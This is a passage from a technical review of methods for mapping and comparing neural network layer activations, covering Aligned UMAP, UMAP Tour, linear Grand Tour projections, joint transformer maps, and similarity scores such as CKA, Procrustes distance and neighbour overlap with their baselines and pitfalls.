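Linked maps still vary between runs. Dadu, Satone and colleagues (2023) report this for Aligned UMAP in *Application of Aligned-UMAP to longitudinal biomedical studies*, although they found the results relatively stable on large datasets. On clinical records from a Parkinson's disease study, raising the linking strength from 0.003 to 0.03 kept each person's positions closer together over time. A smooth path for one person, or for one image across layers, therefore depends on this setting as well as on the data.

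### Linked maps of training and of language-model layers

*NeuroMapper* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses Aligned UMAP to follow a ResNet-50 through training on CIFAR-10. The browser tool maps 10,000 images at several blocks and can display 40,000 points at once. It links maps of the same block at different epochs, not maps of different blocks at the same epoch. A penalty on movement between maps makes more sense across epochs than across layers, because a block keeps the same neurons throughout training and its weights usually change little from one epoch to the next, while two neighbouring layers can perform quite different operations.

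At the fourth block, near the output, a well-fitted model had clearly separate classes, while an overfitted one also had gaps within classes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the overfitted model distinguishes too finely between images of the same class. This is plausible, but they compare only two models and don't measure the gaps, and UMAP can split a class for other reasons. Distances within each class in the full activations would be better evidence.

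*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) applies Aligned UMAP to successive layers of the language model BERT. Each point is one occurrence of a chosen word in a sentence, and lines connect the same occurrence from layer to layer. So that users can check the maps, the tool also clusters the full vectors and links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space. A computational linguist tried it on three words with several meanings.

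Aligned UMAP's maps of the word "post" were misleading in the early layers. They showed distinct clusters, even though the word's vectors were so similar that a clustering program put nearly all of them in one group. UMAP's rescaling can explain part of this, since it can magnify tiny differences. But rescaling alone would keep nearest neighbours in the same cluster, and many of the links between nearest neighbours connected different clusters.

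The alignment penalty may also have contributed. If later layers separate the meanings of "post", the penalty could pull the early points towards those later positions. The case study doesn't compare Aligned UMAP with ordinary UMAP for this word, so we can't tell these explanations apart. Running the same layers with the alignment strength set to zero would show how much of the early separation comes from the penalty.

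The other two words gave different results. For "strike", in two middle layers, Aligned UMAP drew three clusters that matched the full vectors better than PCA did. For "cell", both methods separated mobile phones from the other meanings, but PCA scored better and also separated prison cells from biological cells along its second axis. Three words and one expert are a small sample, but they show that neither method is always better, even within one model.

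### UMAP in fifteen dimensions

UMAP can produce maps with any number of dimensions, and adding dimensions removes some of the ambiguity in flat maps. In the earlier example, four clusters sat at the corners of a square, and swapping two neighbouring ones produced a Procrustes distance of 0.75 between layers with identical graphs. In three dimensions, the clusters could sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, all equally far apart. Swapping any two would then be a reflection, so Procrustes alignment would remove the difference completely. In fifteen dimensions, up to 16 clusters can be equally far apart.

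Li and Scheidegger use 15 dimensions in UMAP Tour, a tool for comparing layers. In one example, UMAP tore a Klein bottle apart in three dimensions but kept it whole in four. A Klein bottle is a closed surface that needs four dimensions to avoid passing through itself. They also measured UMAP's loss on layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. For one middle layer, the loss fell sharply from two to four dimensions, fell slightly from four to eight, and then levelled off. For the output layer, it was still falling at 19 dimensions. They chose 15 as a compromise between accuracy and smooth animation.

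To make the maps, they reduce large convolutional layers by averaging over nearby image positions and then run UMAP separately on each layer, with default settings apart from the number of dimensions. A Procrustes rotation aligns each layer with the last one viewed. The tool then moves every image in a straight line from its old position to its new one. If $Y$ is the old map, $X$ the new one and $Q$ the best rotation, the positions during the transition are

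$$(1 - s)\,Y + s\,XQ$$

as $s$ goes from 0 to 1. This motion is an interpolation by the tool, so the intermediate frames don't correspond to anything the network computes.

Because people can't view 15 dimensions directly, UMAP Tour uses the Grand Tour, a 1985 method that slowly rotates the points in the full space and projects them onto the screen. Two clusters that overlap in one view usually separate in another, so users have to watch for a while or drag points to find a useful angle. A printed figure can show only one of these views, so it loses much of the benefit.

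Li and Scheidegger checked their maps against CKA (centred kernel alignment), a similarity score computed from the full activations of two layers. They trained four convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 and scored pairs of layers with both CKA and the Procrustes similarity of the 15-dimensional maps. The correlations between the two scores were 0.95, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.96. This is good evidence that the maps preserve which layers are broadly alike, but weaker evidence about individual images, because many images could be in the wrong place without much effect on a score for the whole layer. Nearby layers also tend to be more similar than distant ones, so a method that captured little else could still reach a high correlation.

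One study of GoogLeNet used 50,000 ImageNet photographs. An early layer arranged them mainly by colour. A later layer grouped dogs by the direction they faced, which the network's labels don't include. It also had a region of human faces, although few labels concern people. These findings are easy to check by looking at the photographs.

Li and Scheidegger also followed photographs of people with animals. Between that later layer and the pooling layer near the output, pictures of dogs with people moved from a cluster of humans towards the main cluster of dogs. Pictures of people holding fish stayed in place until the last fully connected layer, where they joined the other fish. They conclude that GoogLeNet uses the presence of a person when it classifies other objects. The evidence for the difference in timing between dogs and fish depends on where separately fitted maps place small groups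 of images. Counting how many of each group's nearest neighbours in the full activations are dogs, fish or people would test the difference directly.

The tool can also compare different networks. A middle layer of GoogLeNet and one of ResNet-50 had a similarity of 0.81, and dogs, food and vehicles occupied matching regions in both. Electronics, buildings and clothing formed a cluster in GoogLeNet but were more spread out in ResNet-50.

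### The case for linear projection

A year before UMAP Tour, the same two researchers and a colleague argued against using UMAP for this kind of comparison. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) apply the Grand Tour directly to activations. Their main principle is "data-visual correspondence", which means that the size of a change in the picture should correspond to the size of the change in the data.

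A fixed linear projection places each image using only that image's activations. If $x$ is an image's activation vector and $P$ is a matrix with two perpendicular columns of length 1, the image appears on the screen at $xP$. If its activations change by $\delta$, its point moves by $\delta P$, which can't be longer than $\delta$. In UMAP, changing the activations of a few images can alter the whole layout.

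Their example is a network that learned to recognise most MNIST digits early in training, but the digit 1 only at epoch 14 and the digit 7 only at epoch 21. In a linear view of the output layer, these digits visibly jump to their correct corners. In the UMAP and t-SNE maps, all the points move between epochs, which makes the change hard to see. The network had begun to stabilise by epoch 30, but the UMAP maps of epochs 30, 31 and 32 still looked quite different. This is a strong objection to unaligned maps. Aligned UMAP would reduce the movement by adding a penalty, but that penalty can also hide real changes.

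Linear views also preserve proportions. If a view places sandals, sneakers and ankle boots at the corners of a triangle, an image to which the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 lies halfway along one side, and an image with a third for each lies in the centre. In such a view, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger could see that the network mostly confused two types of shoe at a time. UMAP separated the three classes, but its map did not show whether the network was confusing two of them or all three.

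To compare layers, they use the weights that connect them. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $A$, which they split by singular value decomposition, as in the Procrustes fit:

$$xA = xU\Sigma V^\top$$

Because the Grand Tour already rotates the data, an animation between layers can leave out the rotations $U$ and $V^\top$ and show the layer as a change from $xU$ to $xU\Sigma$, which only scales each axis. For example, a layer that only reverses the sign of every activation keeps the distances between points the same. A naive animation would send all the points across the origin, but with this alignment they stay still. "Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour" uses the alignment to trace the separation of shoes from other items in a clothing classifier back to layer 5.

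In UMAP Tour, Li and Scheidegger reply that linear methods become impractical for large networks. PCA may need many dimensions to cover most of the variation in a large layer, but a browser can animate only a limited number, so a linear method discards the rest. UMAP can summarise more of the relationships between images in the same number of dimensions. Aligning layers by their weights also requires a linear connection between them, while Procrustes can align any two layers, even from different networks.

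These are good practical reasons, but they don't answer the objection about correspondence. UMAP Tour still fits each layer separately, and even in 15 dimensions a small change in the activations can move many points. The earlier article had already suggested combining non-linear reduction with the Grand Tour. It recommends linear methods when shape and proportion matter, and non-linear ones when the question is which points cluster together. There is little reason to use UMAP on an output layer with ten classes. Even for a middle layer with tens of thousands of neurons, a linear view is useful for checking any movement that appears in the UMAP maps.

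### One map for all the layers

A joint map is made by stacking the activation matrices of several layers and fitting UMAP to all the rows at once. Every layer then has the same axes, so no alignment is necessary. The layers must have the same number of columns, and each column must mean the same thing in every layer. Transformers suit this method because all their components share the residual stream, whose coordinates are the same throughout the network. In a convolutional network, column 7 of one layer does not correspond to column 7 of the next.

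Rauber and colleagues considered joint maps for t-SNE and rejected them in many cases, because the computation grows quickly and the map becomes crowded. Hiding the other layers' points doesn't solve the crowding, because the hidden points leave empty spaces that look like gaps between clusters.

A joint map may also show little about which tokens are alike. The residual stream changes only by addition, so a token's vector may be closer to its own vectors in nearby layers than to any other token's. LLaMa-7B has 32 blocks with two additions each, which gives 64 versions of every token. The default neighbour count links each point to 14 others, and these could all be versions of the same token, seven earlier and seven later. The map would then draw each token as a thread through the layers.

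Vector length causes another problem. Ning and colleagues found that lengths in GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B grow gradually through the network, rise sharply in the last block and drop after the final normalisation. Suppose two tokens have vectors of length 1 at right angles in an early layer, and vectors ten times as long in the same directions in a late layer. The Euclidean distance from each token's early vector to its own late vector is 9, but the distance to the other token's early vector is only 1.4. A joint map would group the points by layer, although the layers differ only in scale.

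In the middle layers of both models, the first token of a text has a far longer vector than later tokens. LLaMa-7B normally receives a special start marker in this position, but Ning and colleagues found that almost any token in its vocabulary gets an unusually long vector when it comes first, so the effect is mainly due to the position, not the marker. They left the first token out of most of their maps so that it would not obscure everything else.

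Cosine distance, or scaling every vector to length 1, removes differences in length. It doesn't remove an offset, a constant vector that a layer adds to every token. Take two tokens, $u$ and $v$, with vectors of length 1. One layer adds a vector $a$ of length 3 to both, another adds a vector $b$ of length 3, and all four vectors are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between the same token in the two layers is

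$$\frac{(u + a) \cdot (u + b)}{\|u + a\|\,\|u + b\|} = \frac{1}{10}$$

while that between the two different tokens in the first layer is

$$\frac{(u + a) \cdot (v + a)}{\|u + a\|\,\|v + a\|} = \frac{9}{10}$$

The points again group by layer, although the relationship between the tokens has not changed. Subtracting each layer's average vector before scaling the activations to length 1 removes the offset. It also removes any real shift that affects all tokens equally, so it is worth making the map both ways.

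Ning and colleagues also made a joint PCA projection of the residual stream, with all vectors scaled to length 1. They averaged the vectors over texts or over positions before plotting them, and didn't subtract the overall mean. The layers formed a clear progression in both models. Averaging over the tokens of a text removes much of what distinguishes one token from another and leaves the average vector of each layer. The progression is therefore good evidence that this average changes steadily across layers, but not that the network gradually reorganises the tokens.

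An offset could also explain why the attention and MLP outputs separated in their UMAP maps, which cover the middle blocks (2 to 8 of GPT-2 and 6 to 27 of LLaMa-7B, counting from 0). A constant difference between the average attention output and the average MLP output would be enough to separate them, even with cosine distance. Subtracting each component's average and refitting the map would show whether the outputs also differ in other ways.

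Each LLaMa-7B map was fitted to a random sample of 100,000 vectors from about 5.8 million, or fewer than one per token on average. A vector's neighbours therefore mostly come from other tokens, and the threads largely disappear. But a reader can't follow a single token from layer to layer, because most of its 44 vectors in these blocks are missing from the map.

Random sampling may also explain why extreme outliers appeared in only some of the LLaMa-7B maps. Ning and colleagues suggest that a few unusual vectors cause these outliers whenever the fitted sample includes one of them. If 40 of the 5.8 million vectors were unusual, a sample of 100,000 would include none of them about half the time, but a sample of 500,000 only about 3% of the time. This matches the pattern they saw.

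In each of the two texts whose outliers were traced, all the outliers came from a single component, the MLP of block 20 in the first and the attention of block 19 in the second. On a map coloured by layer, a reader could easily mistake such a group for a special property of that layer. In the second text, nearly all the outliers were the vertical bars mentioned earlier, so the group reflects the formatting of one document at least as much as the role of the layer.

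## Checking layer comparisons against the full activation space

Researchers can compare two layers without mapping them by computing a similarity score directly from their activation matrices. The score does not depend on a starting layout, random draws or a reduction to two dimensions, so it is a useful check on a difference between two maps. But every score is insensitive to some kinds of change, and its value means little without scores from unrelated or untrained layers for comparison.

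### Linear CKA and Procrustes distance

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation matrices of two layers for the same $n$ inputs, after subtracting each neuron's average. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is a simpler way to read it. For each layer, take the inner product of every pair of inputs, which gives a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so it is 1 if they are proportional. The layers can have different numbers of neurons because both tables have the same size.

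Procrustes distance works as it does for maps, with the same centring and scaling, but uses all the neurons instead of two coordinates. The distance is $D = 1 - (\sum \sigma_i)^2$, where the sum now runs over all the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $X^\top Y$. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses $2 - 2\sum \sigma_i$, which ranks pairs of layers in the same order. If the layers differ in width, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) first reduces them to a common width with PCA or pads the narrower one with zeros.

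With this preparation, neither score changes when the neurons are reordered, when the activations are rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, or when the same vector is added to the activations for every input. Without this preparation, rescaling the activations or adding a constant vector changes the Procrustes distance, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025).

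CKA gives more weight to a layer's strongest directions than Procrustes distance does. Suppose a layer varies with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of fifty others, and a second layer keeps only the strong direction, losing a third of the variance. The Procrustes distance is 0.33, but CKA is still 0.998. CKA depends on the fourth powers of the standard deviations, so the strong direction contributes $10^4$ and the other fifty contribute only 50 in total.

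CKA can also hide a gradual change. Williams and colleagues point out that it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. If CKA is 0.87 between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 2 and 3, the dissimilarity $1 - \text{CKA}$ is 0.13 for each step, but it can be 0.5 between layers 1 and 3. Taking the arccosine of CKA avoids this, since it gives angles of 30, 30 and 60 degrees. Comparing distant layers directly is also safer than adding up the steps between them.

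### Overlap of nearest neighbours

UMAP works from nearest neighbours, so the most direct check is to count how many neighbours two layers share. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in the two layers, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i) \right|$$

An overlap of 0.6 with $k = 10$ means that, on average, six of an input's ten neighbours are the same in both layers. Unrelated layers would have an overlap of about $k/(n-1)$, or 0.001 for 10 neighbours among 9,984 images.

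In the example with fifty weak directions, the overlap would be close to zero. Among 10,000 inputs, several hundred have nearly the same value in the strong direction, and the weak directions determine which of them are nearest. The table compares how a change in one of the two layers affects the three scores.

| Change in one layer | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
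| Rotating the activations or reordering the neurons | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying all activations by ten | No effect | No effect after scaling | No effect |
| Adding one vector to every input | No effect | No effect after centring | No effect with Euclidean distance, but possible with cosine |
| Removing many weak directions | Small | Moderate | Often large |
| Moving a whole cluster without changing any neighbours | Can be large | Can be large | No effect |

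The last row shows why neighbour overlap shouldn't be the only check. If two maps place a cluster differently, the cluster may have moved in the activations even when the overlap is high. CKA and Procrustes distance can detect such movement. Li and Scheidegger used CKA in this way to check the 15-dimensional maps of UMAP Tour.

### Testing the scores against network behaviour

Ding and colleagues argue that a good score should be sensitive only to changes that affect what a network can do. They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis. PWCCA matches directions in two layers without accounting for how strongly each layer varies along them.

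The first test compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so changing the seed affected the distance more than changing the layer. CKA distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model, a gap of three layers, while Procrustes distance required a gap of four or five.

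Next, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, weakest first, until each score exceeded the typical distance between models trained with different seeds. To measure the damage, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining activations to recognise whether a film review was positive. Its accuracy was 80% on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing. CKA passed the threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes distance passed it with about 85% deleted and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

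They then measured the rank correlation between each score and the difference in behaviour:

| What varied between the networks or layers | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer depth and seed | Linear classifier, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and seed | Linear classifier, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences that defeat word-matching | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
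| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance because it is never far behind the best score, but CKA did slightly better at comparing layers at different depths. The last two rows show a limitation of all three scores. Networks can behave differently on unusual inputs while their activations on ordinary inputs give little sign of it. Ding and colleagues did not test neighbour overlap, so the reasons for using it are its close relation to UMAP and its low baseline for unrelated layers.

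### Neighbours at matching depths

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) measured neighbour overlap in 24 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, comparing every layer of each model with every layer of the others. Each point was the activation vector of the last token in one of 2,048 web texts. They used cosine distance and 10 neighbours, so the overlap expected by chance is about 0.5%.

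A text's neighbours tended to change with depth within one model, but layers at similar relative depths in different models tended to share neighbours. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model shared none with its own layer 10 but six with layer 40 of the Gemma model. The depths correspond only roughly, since layer 10 is 31% of the way through the Llama model and layer 20 is 48% of the way through the Gemma model.

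For every pair of models, the average overlap was higher at matching depths than elsewhere. Adjacent layers aren't independent, so Wolfram and Schein tested this by resampling whole blocks of layers, and the largest p-value was 0.005. This is good evidence that the neighbours UMAP starts from change between layers, and that the changes aren't specific to one network. It also suggests checking a pattern in one model's maps by looking for it in a second model's activations at a similar depth. Looking only at the second model's maps would be a weaker check, because UMAP can introduce the same error in both models' maps.

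The pattern depends on the inputs. With random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation, the models still shared many neighbours, but layers at matching depths no longer shared the most. Early and late layers mostly grouped strings that ended in the same few characters. Something similar may have happened with the ice-climbing text, since many of its neighbours at the earlier depth ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The last token's activations may reflect how a text ends more than its subject.

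### Shuffled rows and untrained networks

Unrelated layers score above zero on CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected score grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. For two layers of $d$ neurons with random activations, their formula gives a CKA of roughly $d/(n + d)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With the 9,984 images of Meyes and colleagues, that is 0.05 for layers of 512 neurons and 0.56 for layers of 12,544. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the baseline by an amount that is hard to predict.

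Shuffling measures it. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, which pairs each input in one layer with a random input in the other, and recompute the score. They repeat this 200 times and take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

A raw CKA of 0.70 with a $\tau$ of 0.56 becomes 0.32.

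Earlier work had reported that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. After calibration, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap.

Ding and colleagues preferred Procrustes distance, but the BERT layers within each of their tests had the same width, so the baseline was about the same in every comparison. Neighbour overlap is safer for a convolutional network, where one layer may have 25 times as many neurons as another. Adding images doesn't quickly solve the problem. When Williams and colleagues treated every image position as a separate neuron, the estimated distance between two convolutional layers was still rising at 10,000 images.

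Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the scores further. A model with 32 layers and one with 42 have 1,344 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,344 scores will be high even if the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all the layers of one model, record the highest score from each shuffle, and compare the real maximum with those scores.

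Two layers of the same network will almost always align better than they would with shuffled rows, because both respond to the same images. An untrained network of the same design is a harder baseline to beat. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, layer by layer, before and after training. Training raised the average Procrustes alignment score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half, so the untrained networks had already reached about 41% and 17% of the trained scores. Nearly all of the increase came during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off.

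One control for a layer comparison is to run the same images through a network with random weights and map its activations with the same UMAP settings. If these maps change from layer to layer in much the same way as the trained network's, the change comes from the architecture, for example pooling or a narrower layer. The architecture's effect can be large, as Rauber and colleagues showed with an untrained MNIST network.

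Shuffling can also test a single map. If a researcher shuffles each neuron's column of the activation matrix separately, every neuron keeps the same set of activations, but the neurons no longer vary together. Any clusters that still appear in the UMAP map come from the individual neurons' activations or from the algorithm.

### False and missing neighbours on the map

A map can go wrong by placing two points together that are far apart in the activations, or by separating two that are close. *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction* (2021) calls these false neighbours and missing neighbours. Trustworthiness penalises the false ones. In the notation of *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023), slightly adapted, it is

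$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \big(r(i, j) - k\big)$$

where $U_k(i)$ holds the points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ on the map but not in the activations, and $r(i, j)$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the activations. Continuity has the same form, but it sums over the missing neighbours and uses their ranks on the map.

A map can have a trustworthiness score near 1 even if it gets every nearest neighbour wrong. With 9,984 images and $k = 15$, the score is still 0.986 if every neighbour on the map is false but ranks about 150th in the activations. A random map scores about 0.5. A map with only false neighbours may be good enough for a question about broad classes, but not for following individual images, so researchers should also report the share of neighbours preserved.

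Both scores also depend on the neighbourhood size $k$. Vernier and colleagues computed them at 20 values of $k$, from 1% to 20% of the points, to see how quality changes with scale.

Someone can also tune a map to score well. In *Necessary but not Sufficient*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) trained a neural network to do this, starting from a t-SNE map of the HAR dataset. In the maps tuned for trustworthiness and continuity, the points collapsed towards a corner and the classes separated poorly, yet the two scores fell by only 0.02 and 0.01. In a similar example by Telea (2025), trustworthiness fell from 0.99 to 0.98, while the Jaccard similarity of the neighbour lists fell from 0.37 to 0.13. Machado and colleagues conclude that a high score can't prove a map right, although a low one can rule it out. A researcher who tries many settings and keeps the map with the best score runs the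 same risk on a smaller scale.

The neighbourhood hit can also be computed without a map, by counting the classes among an image's nearest neighbours in the activations. Computing it on both the map and the activations for every layer helps separate the network's effect on class separation from UMAP's. If it rises across the maps but hardly changes in the activations, UMAP has produced most of the rise. Vernier and colleagues expected a good map to have a high neighbourhood hit only because they knew the classes in their data were already fairly well separated. If a layer mixes its classes, a faithful map should have a low neighbourhood hit.

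van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, apply a similar idea to the neighbour graph. For each point, they calculate the share of its link weight that goes to points of its own class, and call this precision. If precision is high but the classes overlap on the map, the fault lies in the drawing. If precision is already low, no choice of minimum distance or starting layout will separate the classes, though a different neighbour count might.

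### A noise floor for differences between maps

A difference between the maps of two layers is meaningful only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of one layer. Ding and colleagues similarly used the distance between models with different seeds as their threshold. For maps, the threshold can come from the Procrustes distances between runs that share a starting layout and differ only in their random draws. The numbers below are invented and assume five runs per layer.

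| Maps compared (invented numbers) | Average Procrustes distance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 with layer 3 | 0.05 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Layer 4 with layer 4 | 0.06 | 0.03–0.09 |
| Layer 3 with layer 4 | 0.07 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Layer 3 with layer 8 | 0.35 | 0.30–0.41 |

A map of layer 3 and a map of layer 4 might be 0.08 apart, but two maps of layer 3 can be that far apart too. The maps are therefore not good evidence that the two layers differ. The distance to layer 8 is far above the noise, so that difference is worth investigating.

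Suppose the full activations of layers 3 and 4 have a neighbour overlap of 0.62. More than a third of the neighbours then differ between the layers, but the Procrustes distance between the maps barely changes if these differences are within clusters. When that distance is below the noise floor, the activations may still differ in ways the map comparison didn't detect.

The same runs can test whether a change in the neighbourhood hit is larger than the noise. Suppose the hit averages 0.84 on the maps of layer 3 and 0.88 on those of layer 4, and varies by 0.01 between runs. The rise is larger than the noise, but repeating the runs won't reveal whether UMAP has exaggerated it. If the hit computed on the full activations is 0.79 for layer 3 and 0.80 for layer 4, UMAP has turned a rise of one percentage point into four.

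For a stricter noise floor, the researcher can also use a different random half of the images for each run. Any two halves share about a quarter of all the images, and the researcher can align and compare the maps on those. If the claim is about an architecture instead of one trained network, the runs should also include networks trained from different seeds.

### Distances and tests in published maps

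Published research often omits such checks. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that included a plot of dimensionality-reduced data. Of these, 46 (65%) compared several clusters in the text, and 34 (48%) interpreted regions or axes of the plot. Cashman and colleagues write that papers commonly treated distances between clusters as real even when the method doesn't preserve them, but they don't give a count.

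Most of the papers used PCA, a linear projection in which distances between clusters have some meaning, so the 65% is not an error rate. The review also excluded computer science, so it doesn't measure how often interpretability researchers make this mistake. Most papers named their software but not their settings, usually because they used the defaults. Without the settings, readers can't rule out that someone chose them to suit a hypothesis.

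Several papers also report statistical tests, such as t-tests, on the reduced data. Cashman and colleagues call such data "double-dipped", because the reduction has already distorted them. The problem is worst when the same data also define the groups. For example, if 100 numbers drawn from a single bell curve are split at the middle, a t-test comparing the halves gives a $t$ of about 13. The split alone produces this seemingly overwhelming evidence for two groups.

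The equivalent mistake with layers is to notice two clusters of shoes on the map of layer 5 and then test whether their activations differ. They almost certainly will, since UMAP drew the clusters from those activations. Setting aside half of the images doesn't fully solve this if the researcher sorts the new images into the two clusters by their activations, because that splits the bell curve again. A sound test uses information that wasn't used to draw the map, such as whether people who haven't seen the map can tell the two groups of shoes apart.
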